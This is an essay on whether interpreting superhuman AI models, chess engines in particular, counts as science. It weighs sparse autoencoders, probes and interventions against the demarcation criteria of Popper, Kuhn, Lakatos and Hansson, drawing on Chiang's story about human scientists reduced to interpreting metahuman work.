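# Whether interpreting superhuman machine models can count as science

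## The question and the terms it needs

Interpretability is the part of machine-learning research that tries to explain, in human terms, what a trained model computes and why. Early work mostly studied models that did things people also do, such as recognising a car in a photograph. Some of the models studied now do their task better than any human. Chess programs were among the first of these, and programs that predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence do something no unaided person can. Researchers take such systems apart and study their output to find out what they have learned. It is not obvious whether the result is science, pseudoscience, or something less familiar, such as an immature science, a craft, or a kind of textual scholarship. Pseudoscience here means inquiry that its practitioners present as reliable science although it lacks the reliability they claim.

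Ted Chiang's one-page story "Catching crumbs from the table", published in *Nature* on 1 June 2000, is a well-known fictional statement of the idea that scientists could end up as textual scholars. Chiang renamed it "The Evolution of Human Science" for his 2002 collection, according to Black Gate's *Birthday Reviews*. The story takes the form of an editorial in a future science journal, which opens by asking what human scientists are for once research has advanced beyond them. In *Scientists and Their Discoveries*, Herche and Kern (2025) treat that question as a programme for Chiang's fiction in general.

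In the story, a gene therapy given before birth has produced "metahumans", who share their findings by a direct neural link that ordinary brains cannot use. Journals for ordinary humans publish second-hand translations that puzzle even the most brilliant readers. Nobody has submitted original research to these journals for 25 years. The remaining human scientists have turned to hermeneutics, the disciplined interpretation of texts or artefacts made by others.

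Human scientists interpret metahuman work in three ways. Some decipher the translated publications, and recent experiments have confirmed one scholar's reading of ten-year-old papers on the genetics of tissue compatibility. Others reverse-engineer metahuman devices to learn the physical principles that make them work, not to make rival products. The newest activity, which the editorial describes as the most speculative, is remote sensing of metahuman research sites. Researchers are arguing over an odd neutrino signal from a collider under the Gobi Desert. They measure the signal with a portable detector, also a metahuman device, whose workings they don't understand.

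Chiang's fictional editor calls hermeneutics a legitimate method of scientific inquiry that adds to human knowledge just as original research did, and suggests that humans may spot applications that metahumans overlook. Critics in the story call the work a waste of time, like researching bronze when steel is available. The editor answers that the comparison fails because humans and metahumans are not competing. This exchange is about whether the work is worth doing, and it leaves open whether the readings are right, since even reliable readings can be a waste of time. The story's only evidence about reliability comes from the experiments on tissue compatibility, and there is no similar evidence in the dispute over the collider.

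A particle theorist who blogs as 4gravitons thinks the practice is already familiar. *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020) uses the theorist's own work as its example, calculating the probabilities that particles collide in various ways. Theorists do these calculations with Feynman's diagrams, an old and slow method, then search the resulting formulas for patterns that would give a shortcut. Sometimes they can prove that a pattern holds. At other times they have seen it repeatedly, so they assume it will continue and see whether it does. The diagrams already contain every pattern, but in a form that no human can use. The comparison is good, except that a physicist can run the slow method on a new case and catch a false pattern, while Chiang's scholars often have no such method.

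### The model, the world and the output

"Interpreting a superhuman model" can mean explaining the model, learning about the world through the model, or making sense of the model's output. Writers switch between these meanings, and good evidence for one kind of interpretation can be poor evidence for another.

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model by tracing the internal causes of its behaviour step by step. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical standard for success, under which someone understands a network's decisions if knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or reach some other practical goal such as controlling it.

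Learning about the world by inspecting a model is called "microscope AI". Evan Hubinger published the proposal in 2019 in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, a summary of the opinions of Olah, who then led an interpretability team at OpenAI. Hubinger warns that everything in it is his own interpretation of Olah. Under the proposal, people would train a model to predict some body of data, inspect it with interpretability tools, and act on what they find. In Olah's example, as Hubinger reports it, people would inspect Google Translate to gain the linguistic knowledge it must contain in order to translate, rather than use it to get translations. Part of the appeal was safety, since a model that only predicts takes no actions of its own, although Olah reportedly doubted that microscopes could compete with systems that act.

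Sharkey and colleagues argue that if a model beats every human-designed tool in a scientific field, that suggests it represents something about the world that people do not know. Interpreting the model could then lead to a discovery. But its performance would not prove this, because a model could also win by adding up thousands of weak, uninteresting cues, with nothing inside it that a scientist would call a concept or a law.

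Understanding a model's output does not require looking inside the model. For this reason, the computational biologist Matthew Carter separates his worry in *The Legibility Problem* (2026) from mechanistic interpretability. He asks whether people will understand the output of AI systems that do science, regardless of how well they can see inside those systems.

Chess shows how the three come apart. Suppose a strong engine gives up a pawn for no reason that a grandmaster can see.

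A researcher who wants to explain the model asks what happened in the network, and might claim that it was already representing a later move in the same line. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), by Jenner and colleagues, tests a claim of this kind on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero. They overwrote the network's activity at the squares where certain future moves would land, and the output changed far more than when they did the same at other squares. If it had not, the claim would have been wrong. Such a claim can be right and still mislead about what the network will play. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a paper on learned priors overriding look-ahead, tabulates the probabilities of the candidate moves in one position, layer by layer. A move to e5 leads at layer 7 with 48.65% but ends at 0.17%,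 while a check on h2 starts at 16.54% and ends at 92.87%, so anyone who predicted the network's choice from layer 7 would have named the wrong move.

A player who wants to learn about chess asks instead whether the sacrifice is sound and in what kind of position. The evidence for that comes from further play and analysis. If the opponent's best reply wins the pawn and leaves the player with no compensation, the lesson is false, however accurately the researcher described the network.

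The commentator in the broadcast booth sees only the engine's moves, so "It wants the open file" is an interpretation of output. It becomes less plausible if the engine never uses the file, or if it makes the same sacrifice in a version of the position where the file stays closed. People can benefit from output without such an interpretation. Carter points out that today's top grandmasters are stronger than any earlier generation because they study engine lines, even though the engines often play "too far past the human frontier" for anyone to follow fully.

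So a coach can learn something true about chess from a wrong explanation of the network, and a researcher can describe the network accurately even when its evaluation of the position is wrong. This distinction fits Chiang's scholars only roughly. Deciphering papers is work on output, while dismantling a device to learn physics is closer to microscope AI, though someone has to explain the device along the way.

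### How training makes a network, and how researchers look inside

Programmers write the rules of an ordinary program, whereas the developers of a neural network write a training procedure that produces whatever rules the network follows. A network is a long chain of simple arithmetical operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large language model has billions or even trillions. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025) explains that a language model's parameters start out random. The model predicts the next word of a text, and a separate algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct word more likely, repeating this trillions of times. AlphaZero got its parameters from games against itself, without using any human games. Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, quotes Olah's remark that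 such systems are "grown more than they are built". Researchers can read every parameter and record the activity (the "activations") of every component on any input. No neuroscientist has data like that, but the data alone do not explain how the network works.

**Features.** A feature is a pattern of activity inside a network that researchers take to stand for something, such as a wheel, a French word or a threatened king. Single neurons, the network's smallest working units, often don't match single features, because many neurons respond to unrelated things like cats and cars. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own overlapping combination of neurons. Bereska and Gavves (2024) describe a toy version in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. A list of features $x$ is compressed into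 fewer dimensions, $h = Wx$, and then recovered as $x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Two dimensions can represent five features fairly well if few of them are active at once. Researchers haven't settled exactly what a feature is, and Bereska and Gavves call the notion "central yet elusive".

A **probe** is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read a given property from a network's activations. It can find only what somebody thought to label. For *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero for ideas from chess manuals, including the "bishop pair", the advantage of still having both bishops. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) recounts that this idea showed up most clearly late in training and in the middle to late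 layers. The result is interesting because AlphaZero cannot have copied the idea from human games. The choice of labels also matters. Researchers who probed a model of the board game Othello at first needed a complicated probe to identify "black" and "white" pieces, but a simple linear probe was enough when they labelled the pieces "mine" and "the opponent's". A probe can also pick up information that the network holds but does not use when it chooses a move, as *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) states for chess.

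**Sparse autoencoders** are an attempt to find features without naming them first. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first network's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, roughly $x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$, where the $d_i$ are the dictionary entries and nearly all the weights $f_i$ are zero on any one input. Amodei reports that Anthropic, the company he heads, found over 30 million features in one mid-sized commercial model, among them "genres of music that express discontent", and guesses that even a small model may hold a billion concepts. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) applies the method to Leela to look for strategic ideas nobody had listed. Rewriting the activations loses information, though. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers ran GPT-4 on activations rebuilt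 from a 16-million-entry dictionary, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

An **intervention** is a deliberate change to a model's activations, made to see whether the output changes as an interpretation predicts. For example, a researcher records the activations for "the capital of Italy is" and pastes some of them into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the pasted part carries something that distinguishes the two prompts. The test doesn't detect what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. Researchers can also amplify a feature. When Anthropic amplified one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Unlike probes, which find only correlations, interventions test for causes. But removing a component can change little even if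 the component matters, because other parts may take over its function. Quanta Magazine describes cases of this "self-repair".

### What superhuman performance adds

When a probe finds the bishop pair in a chess model, any club player can say what the bishop pair is and which positions contain it, so researchers can check the finding against answers known before the experiment. They can usually check odd findings this way too. A small network trained on clock arithmetic (where 9 plus 5 makes 2) turned out to use a version of the Fourier transform. Researchers recognised the method only in retrospect, but they already knew the right answer to every sum and what a Fourier transform was.

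A superhuman model takes the answer key away just where the interpreter most wants it. Its advantage over people may rest on machine-only concepts, ones that the model uses and humans do not yet have. Nobody can label examples of such a concept, so nobody can train a probe for it. A sparse autoencoder may offer a candidate, but then a person has to look at the inputs that activate it and say what they have in common, and Sharkey and colleagues warn that people doing this tend to project their own ideas onto the model. In ordinary interpretability a silly label looks silly. Here a deep idea and a mistake can look the same, because both are unfamiliar. (Bereska and Gavves expect more unfamiliarity as models improve; whether some concepts lie beyond human grasp altogether is a further question.)

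An interpreter can still check an interpretation by predicting what an intervention will do, testing a claimed regularity in nature or in a board game, or seeing whether people who learn the concept get better at the task. But the interpreter can no longer quickly compare the interpretation with what everyone already knows, a check that interpretability has relied on heavily.

How much of this applies today depends on which models are superhuman, and at what. A superhuman model is a trained system that outperforms the best humans at a stated task, and the term means little without the task. Chess is a clear case. Carter quotes the organisers of the last World Computer Chess Championship, held in October 2024, as saying that humans cannot beat the top programs and that making them stronger has no real research value. Predicting protein structures from sequence is another clear case. A less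 famous one is guessing the next word of a text, at which a model one hundredth the size of GPT-3 (a language model from 2020) already beats people.

Mathematics has become the contested case of late 2026. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving a Millennium Prize problem and then several hundred other open problems. In *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis. If the proofs hold up, machines have done things in mathematics that no human had managed. That would not yet make them better mathematicians than humans, because the job also includes choosing the problems and making the answers intelligible to colleagues.

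Broader claims of superhuman ability have weaker support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI had gone within the year from mostly less smart than the best scientists to mostly smarter. A Bulgarian news report of the talk, Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, objects that he offered no concrete evidence. Being "smarter" is also not a task that anyone can score. Measurement is getting harder too, as the research group METR says in the full title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). And a model can be superhuman at one task and very bad at another. Skillprint's *Which AI Collaborates Best with Humans?* (2026) reports that all-human teams won 84% of the time at a cooperative platform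 game in which a virtual rope ties the players together, against 14% for teams of AI models that included GPT-6 Astra. That is a company's press release, and the human figure rests on 25 games, so it deserves little weight except as an illustration.

The word "superhuman" also has to be applied to the right system. A chess engine like Leela combines a network with a search program that tries thousands of continuations, and no human can beat the combination. Much of the interpretability work on chess, including Jenner and colleagues', studies the network alone. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) claims only grandmaster-level strength for the model it studies, which puts the model among strong human professionals but not clearly above them.

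## What makes an inquiry scientific, and how interpretability measures up

Philosophers have disagreed for almost a century about how to tell science from non-science, which they call the demarcation problem. Sven Ove Hansson observes in *Science and Pseudo-Science* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008, revised July 2025) that there is much more agreement on particular cases than on general criteria. Almost all philosophers reject astrology and accept chemistry, but they disagree about why.

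So no single criterion can settle whether interpretability is a science. The criteria are still useful, partly because they apply at different scales, and interpretability measures up differently at each. Karl Popper's criterion applies to a single statement, Thomas Kuhn's to the daily work of a research community, and Imre Lakatos's to a series of theories that replace one another over years.

### Claims that could turn out wrong

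Popper held that a scientific statement must be capable of "conflicting with possible, or conceivable observations". This criterion depends only on the statement's logical form, so a false statement can be scientific. Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, shows that in 1933 Popper wanted to separate empirical science from metaphysics, and that he did not present the same criterion as a way to tell science from pseudoscience until a 1957 lecture.

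Many interpretability claims can be tested. For example, Jenner and colleagues' experiment could have refuted their claim that Leela's network looks ahead. It is harder to tell whether a bare label can be tested. Researchers often say that some component of a language model "is an induction head", meaning roughly that it continues patterns that appeared earlier in the text. McCann (2026) complains in *Polymorphism Is Rotation* that a sceptical reader can't tell from such a label whether somebody has found a mechanism or has "fit a story to noise".

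McCann, an independent researcher, set four numerical pass marks before analysing a tiny network, with 104,448 parameters, that tracks nested brackets. One was for the network's outputs, one was for its parameters, and two required a correlation above 0.99 between the predicted and measured effects of altering or removing parts of the network. McCann's explanation of the network failed the output test, with 1.74 times the permitted discrepancy. It passed the other three, but McCann warns that those passes mean nothing. The explanation consisted of the network's own parameters with notes attached, so the parameters were bound to match, and the method for predicting the effects was mathematically equivalent to measuring them. When McCann applied the same explanation to separately trained copies of the network, the correlations fell to between 0.52 and 0.69.

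A claim can therefore include a number and a threshold and still have no way to fail. Nobody could detect this by examining the claim's logical form, as Popper told people to do.

Critics object more generally that most pseudosciences make falsifiable claims that are known to be false. Astrology, for example, has failed its tests many times. Popper answered that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its promoters break "the methodological rule that we must accept falsification". That rule is about people's conduct, and McCann followed it in a small way by reporting the failed marks.

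### The "strange science"

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) builds falsifiability into a definition of the field and calls interpretability "the strange science". Natural sciences such as biology study physical things by experiment, and formal sciences such as algebra study abstract structures by proof. A trained network is an artificial, formal object, a mathematical function whose parameters are all known. But researchers learn about it mostly by observing, guessing and experimenting, as biologists do with cells, and little by proving theorems. Unlike physicists, who look for mathematics to describe what they observe, interpretability researchers already have the mathematics and need observations to understand it.

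They also argue that a network that does well on inputs it never saw in training must have internal structure that produces its answers, and that an explanation can match that structure or fail to. They call this match explanatory faithfulness.

Both of these unusual features have precedents. Metallurgists experiment on alloys that people made, and number theorists compute millions of cases before anyone attempts a proof. If anything, this helps Ayonrinde and Jaburi, since metallurgy is widely accepted as a science. But their argument shows only that networks are a fit subject for science. It doesn't show that interpretability studies them scientifically, just as astrology isn't a science even though the stars are a fit subject for one.

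Their definition limits mechanistic interpretability to explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. Hypothetical claims about a chess engine that combines a network with a search program show what each term rules out.

An explanation is model-level if it concerns the network itself rather than the software system around it. "The network favours the check on h2 because of its activity at the h2 square" is model-level, but "The engine gave up the pawn because its search found a forced win" is not, even if it is true, because the search program lies outside the network. This is awkward for anyone interested in superhuman models, because a complete mechanistic explanation of the network would leave out whatever the search adds to the superhuman play. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept this limit and say that the field's focus on models is a historical accident.

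Ontic explanations refer to things that are really there. A claim about a particular direction in the network's activations is ontic because a researcher can find and alter that direction. "The network values a bishop at three and a half pawns" is not ontic if the figure summarises the network's play without corresponding to anything inside it, although an opponent might find the summary useful.

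A causal-mechanistic explanation must trace an unbroken chain of causes from input to output. "This component copies information from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one, and the next layer uses it to make the earlier move more probable" has the right form. "The network sacrifices more often when the enemy king is exposed" only describes a correlation. Saying what a component is for, as in "the heart is for pumping blood", doesn't trace the chain either.

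A claim is falsifiable, in Popper's sense, if some possible observation would count against it. "Blocking this component will lower the move's probability more than blocking any other" is falsifiable, but "the network has a feel for the initiative" isn't until somebody says what would count against it.

Much published work falls short of this definition. For example, Anthropic's label for one feature, "genres of music that express discontent", describes what activates the feature but not what the network does with it. Using the definition to defend the field is also somewhat circular, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi's terms exclude unfalsifiable claims about a network from mechanistic interpretability. Any field, even homeopathy, could be defended this way if it were defined to include only the work that succeeds.

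Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that interpreters are not neutral. Researchers who train a sparse autoencoder assume from the start that features are rarely active and combine by addition. How precise an explanation needs to be depends on its purpose, and they quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They compare the field to climate science and public health, where practical aims also shape what researchers study and how much evidence they demand. These influences don't disqualify interpretability as a science, since all scientific observation depends on theory to some extent. But the assumptions come from human expectations about how concepts work, and those expectations are most likely to be wrong for a superhuman model.

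### Choosing between explanations that survive

Researchers can use falsifiability to eliminate explanations, but not to rank those that remain. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with two teams' explanations of how the same network performs one algebraic task. Both explanations looked valid, but they contradict each other.

Their remedy is a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that are supposed to make an explanation more likely to be true. They take the list from four traditions in the philosophy of science. The Bayesian virtues include accuracy, which is how probable the explanation $E$ makes the observed data $x$, and precision, which is how narrowly it commits itself. Another is co-explanation, the credit an explanation earns for connecting facts rather than handling them one at a time:

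$$\mathrm{CoEx}(E)=\log\frac{P(x\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}$$

Suppose an explanation implies that two components each have a 1/2 chance of switching on and always switch on together. The probability that both switch on is then 1/2, compared with 1/4 if they were independent. If both do switch on, the explanation's score is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of these probabilities, log₂ 2, or one bit. Unification is this score averaged over the data that might have been observed.

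From Kuhn they take consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success with data that nobody had when they made the explanation. Machine-learning researchers will recognise fruitfulness as performance on a test set. From the physicist David Deutsch comes the idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi formalise this by asking whether any small edit to $E$ would raise

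$$\log P(x\mid E)-k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. An added exception that improves the fit by three bits and costs ten bits of complexity lowers the score by seven, so it should stay out. The last virtue is lawfulness, or appeal to general principles that hold across networks. They conclude that current methods neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and lawfulness. Of the methods they examine, they think best of "compact proofs", which turn an explanation of a network into a short formal proof about its performance.

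The framework is a good checklist, but it has two weaknesses. First, most interpretations are English phrases that assign no probabilities, so someone has to invent the numbers before applying the formulas. Second, simpler interpretations aren't obviously more likely to be true here. If a model wins by adding up thousands of weak cues, as Sharkey and colleagues' review allowed, the true explanation is long and complicated, and a preference for simple ones will mislead researchers.

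### How four families of methods rate

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that interpretability could help evaluate models if its claims met three standards. A claim is falsifiable if a targeted test could prove it wrong, and reproducible if the method finds the same mechanism across runs and slightly altered inputs. It is predictive if it correctly forecasts what the model will do in untested conditions.

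They rate four families of methods: sparse autoencoders, probes, concept bottleneck models, and attention methods. Developers build concept bottleneck models so that every answer passes through a layer of concepts named by experts. Attention methods show which parts of an input the model weighs most heavily.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
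| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None of the four meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility because the features they find change with the data. Lee and colleagues cite a feature, found in text formatted as conversation, that seemed to govern a chat model's refusals but did not carry over to ordinary web text. Steering a model with such features also works on only some inputs.

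An interpretation can fit all of a model's training data and still be wrong. Imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A researcher finds a neuron that is active for every doctor and makes the model choose masculine Spanish words. The neuron could represent "male" or "doctor", and if it represents "doctor", the model is biased. The training data can't be used to tell which interpretation is right, because the two predict different behavior only on new kinds of input.

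The table records judgements from a position paper, and Lee and colleagues give no procedure for scoring it. Five of its twelve cells are "maybe". The table also rates whole methods, although McCann's experiment shows that a single method can produce some claims that can fail and others that can't. It has no separate row for interventions, which produced the strongest evidence about Leela. So a particular claim could meet all three standards even though no family of methods does so reliably.

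Interpretability has also had some practical successes. Lee and colleagues report that a model's assessments of knee arthritis from X-rays improved significantly when experts corrected its intermediate concepts. But concept bottlenecks, the only family with a clear "yes" for falsifiability, depend on experts who can name the concepts in advance, so they are a poor fit for a superhuman model whose advantage lies in concepts no expert has.

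### Puzzles and paradigms

Kuhn thought Popper had mistaken science's rare revolutions for its everyday work. In what Kuhn called normal science, researchers accept a shared framework, or paradigm, and solve puzzles within it. An astronomer whose prediction fails can take better measurements or adjust the theory. Astrologers also had failures, but "no man, however skilled, could make use of them" to improve astrology. Popper replied that astrologers solve puzzles too, and that Kuhn had replaced a rational test with a sociological one.

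Interpretability researchers have made use of their failures. Neurons that responded to unrelated things led them to the idea of superposition, and then to sparse autoencoders. The field looks much more like astronomy than astrology by Kuhn's puzzle-solving test.

People in the field more often ask whether interpretability has a paradigm at all. Lee Sharkey, first author of the review of open problems, argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that it always had one. Sharkey traces its ideas to computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older study of artificial neural networks. Neuroscientists already believed that networks represent things and that many neurons can share a representation. They also already intervened on brains by cooling or burning parts of them. Sharkey considers this inheritance unfortunate because computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount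 of progress.

Sharkey sees two waves within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers tried to show that networks contain any interpretable structure, until a crisis arose over neurons with several meanings, which neuroscientists had observed since perhaps 1998. The second wave began in 2022 with detailed work on superposition. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* dates a new crisis from 2025 and lists the anomalies this second wave has run into. Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries miss features, while large ones split a feature into pieces that do not seem basic either. Features also lie in regular geometric arrangements that the theory does not explain.

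Sharkey's tentative solution is to decompose the network's parameters instead of its activations. The pieces must add up to the original parameters, each should be simple, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. Adam Shai, commenting on the post, replaced "parameter" with "activation" in part of the argument and found that it still made sense, which casts doubt on how new the proposal is. Sharkey replied that it was not yet a new wave. Another commenter, TsviBT, asked what to call a field that lacks any "remotely satisfactory" paradigm for the parts that matter, if not pre-paradigmatic. Sharkey conceded that the answer is subjective, and that the term might well fit interpretability if one sees it as a branch of machine learning.

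*Mech interp lacks good paradigms* makes the opposite case with a joke about a researcher studying a component that is more active when the system is warmer, but also when two separated gases mix. The researcher concludes that it "must be polysemantic". Anyone who has studied thermodynamics will think of entropy. The component may have a single meaning that the researcher lacks the concept for.

Kuhn also expected scientists in a crisis to turn to philosophy. In *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, elsiejang1 considers Sharkey's post an example of philosophy of science because it clarifies a muddled concept and questions inherited assumptions. The dispute over the paradigm is about how mature the field is. A crisis would not be evidence that the field is pseudoscience, because Kuhn described crises as something that happens in sciences.

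### Is the programme getting anywhere?

Lakatos found Popper's criterion odd because a theory can satisfy it without any evidence in its favour. He judged whole research programmes instead. In the passage reproduced as *Science as Successful Prediction*, he accepts a new theory as scientific only if it "leads to the discovery of novel facts". A programme is progressive if its successive theories make surprising predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if its theories only accommodate known facts.

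Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made a charge of this kind against interpretability in "The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability" (2025). They argued that more than a decade of effort had produced little of practical use, and that large models may be too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person can follow. Earlier that year, a Google DeepMind team had tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, spotting harmful requests unlike those in the training examples, and found that simple probes did better. The team published this work, which Sharkey calls the straw that broke the camel's back, and announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

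Some of the field's recent history fits Lakatos's description of degeneration, in which repairs fix known defects but predict nothing else. Sparse autoencoders tended to underestimate how strongly features were active, so researchers redesigned them to correct the error. Researchers have also repaired other defects, and Sharkey complains that some of these repairs don't fit together.

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford University, is among the defenders of interpretability research. One point in the field's favour is that the move from neurons to superposition was progressive in Lakatos's sense, because it implied that a large sparse dictionary should contain cleaner units than the neurons do, and researchers found that it did. The DeepMind result shows that sparse autoencoders were worse detectors than a probe on a task with labelled examples. They could still be useful for exploring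 a superhuman model, where researchers lack labels, but the result removes one reason for trusting them.

McCann's paper, from May 2026, contains a prediction that Lakatos might have liked. Researchers had compared sparse autoencoders from separately trained copies of a network, found that their dictionary entries matched closely, and concluded that the copies had learned the same features. McCann reproduced the match, pairing 98% of the features, and then ran one copy's autoencoder on the other copy's activations. It always did worse than guessing the average. McCann hypothesized that the copies hold the same features in rotated coordinates. After a single rotation, estimated from one batch of data, the autoencoder worked nearly as well as on its own network.

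So far this only accommodates an anomaly. But if the rotation is random, its distance from no rotation at all should have a particular size. For $d$ dimensions,

$$\lVert R-I\rVert^2 = 2d-2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and the trace of a large random rotation is close to zero, so the distance should be about $\sqrt{2d}$. With 512 dimensions that is 32. McCann found agreement to within 0.1% across nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model.

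This is one preprint by one researcher, and a model with 70 million parameters is far from superhuman at any interesting task. Rotation also can't explain all the differences between learned features. Lee and colleagues cite work by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learned different features, and when two autoencoders are trained on the same network, there is no rotation to correct. Still, the result confirmed a risky prediction. The programme's record looks progressive on small networks and fairly poor on practical tasks in large ones.

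How much that matters depends on whose criterion one uses. Lakatos would call a programme that stops progressing pseudoscientific, however hard its members work to revive it. Paul Thagard's 1978 criterion also requires that the community make little effort to solve its problems and be selective about the evidence. Researchers who publish their own negative results don't fit that description, even if Hendrycks and Hiscott are right about the lack of progress.

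### Whether "pseudoscience" is the right charge

In 1983 Larry Laudan argued that philosophers should give up trying to demarcate science from pseudoscience. He thought no criterion based on how knowledge works could separate the two, and that a criterion too vague to classify every case was no better than none. He suggested calling claims unreliable rather than pseudoscientific.

Hansson thinks Laudan asked for too much precision. The distinction between well-written and badly written texts is useful even though nobody can draw a sharp line between them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have returned to the demarcation problem since Laudan. Some no longer demand necessary and sufficient conditions, and others supplement a general definition with criteria for each discipline. Hansson also distinguishes defining pseudoscience from diagnosing a particular case,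 both of which are called "demarcation". Philosophers can supply the definition, much as a textbook defines bacterial disease, but the diagnosis takes an expert in the subject.

By his own definition, a claim is pseudoscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge available on its subject and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to make it seem the most reliable knowledge. Three imaginary biochemists illustrate the second condition. The first misreads a single experiment about a muscle protein, and the second does sloppy work on all sorts of topics. Both are doing bad science, but only the third is a pseudoscientist, because this one keeps producing sloppy experiments in support of the same rejected theory about the protein.

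By this definition, mislabelled features are at worst bad science, however many there are. It would be pseudoscience if, for example, a company kept insisting that its feature labels proved a model safe after tests had discredited the labels, and blamed every failed test on too small a dictionary. In their published work, researchers mostly acknowledge the problems with their methods. Sharkey, for example, helped introduce sparse autoencoders to the field and then wrote the list of their anomalies.

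Hansson's definition of pseudoscience has a gap, however, when applied to superhuman models. A claim must conflict with reliable knowledge to count as pseudoscience, and nobody has reliable knowledge about a concept that only a machine has. Even a worthless interpretation of such a concept therefore can't be pseudoscience. It is also hard to find anyone qualified to judge the interpretation, because Hansson would send a doubtful chemical claim to chemists, but a grandmaster can't judge a claim about what a chess engine understands better than any grandmaster. Specialists in the interpretation method can still help by testing it, for instance where there is nothing to find or on a system whose workings they already know. These tests measure reliability, so Laudan's plainer word may serve better here than "pseudoscience", which Hansson wants to keep.

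### Immature science, craft or scholarship

Much non-science is not pseudoscience, and "science" in English is a narrow word. Other descriptions may fit interpretability better.

Interpretability looks most like an immature science, at least in its research on the model itself, because researchers share puzzles and disagree about the basic units. But the label is easy to claim, since researchers in any field with poor results can say that the field is young. It would be more convincing if researchers started to resolve their disputes, for example by settling what a feature is, or if independent teams explaining the same network began to agree.

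A craft is judged differently, by whether its methods work. Lee and colleagues describe Sieve, a set of sparse autoencoders for code. Its developers improved a language model's performance on problems that needed regular expressions, a notation for searching text, by amplifying related features. They could do that without knowing whether a feature is a real unit of the network. The DeepMind team also judged sparse autoencoders by whether they worked, and a simpler tool did better on the team's task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi deny that interpretability can be pure engineering, because its tools contain theoretical assumptions. That isn't decisive, since engineers often rely on assumptions they know to be false. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, give a better reason for wanting more than craft. They argue that safety requires understanding how trained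 systems work as a whole, and that studying them piece by piece does not provide this understanding.

The work of Chiang's human scientists most resembles humanistic scholarship, as does any attempt to make sense of a model's output. Such work can still count as science in the sense of the German word *Wissenschaft*, which covers the humanities as well as the natural sciences and which Hansson prefers for this purpose. Holocaust deniers misrepresent history much as creationists misrepresent biology, so scholarship in the humanities can also be reliable or fraudulent. Interpretability researchers therefore still have to show that their readings are right, even if their work is called hermeneutics.

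Interpreters of machines have one advantage over most scholars, which is that they can produce new evidence when they need it. Unlike a classicist, who can't get any new writing from Thucydides, someone with a theory about a chess engine can always test it by setting up a new position and seeing what the engine plays.

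## Whether a machine's concepts can lie beyond human grasp

An interpreter can set up as many new positions for a chess engine as time allows, but the extra evidence helps only if a person can understand what the engine is doing. Some writers expect the best models to use ideas that no human mind can hold, however well someone explains them. Others think that people with enough time and good enough tools can understand any idea a model uses. The two groups disagree partly about machines and partly about what understanding is.

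### What it takes to understand something

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022), Krenn, Pollice and colleagues imagine an oracle that correctly predicts every particle-physics experiment, every chemical reaction and the function of every protein. Scientists would find it enormously useful but would still want to know how it made its predictions. In their view, AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had so far been an oracle of this kind. Similarly, they argue that a hypothetical record-breaking battery material could transform an industry without adding to anyone's understanding if chemists couldn't apply the principles behind it to anything else.

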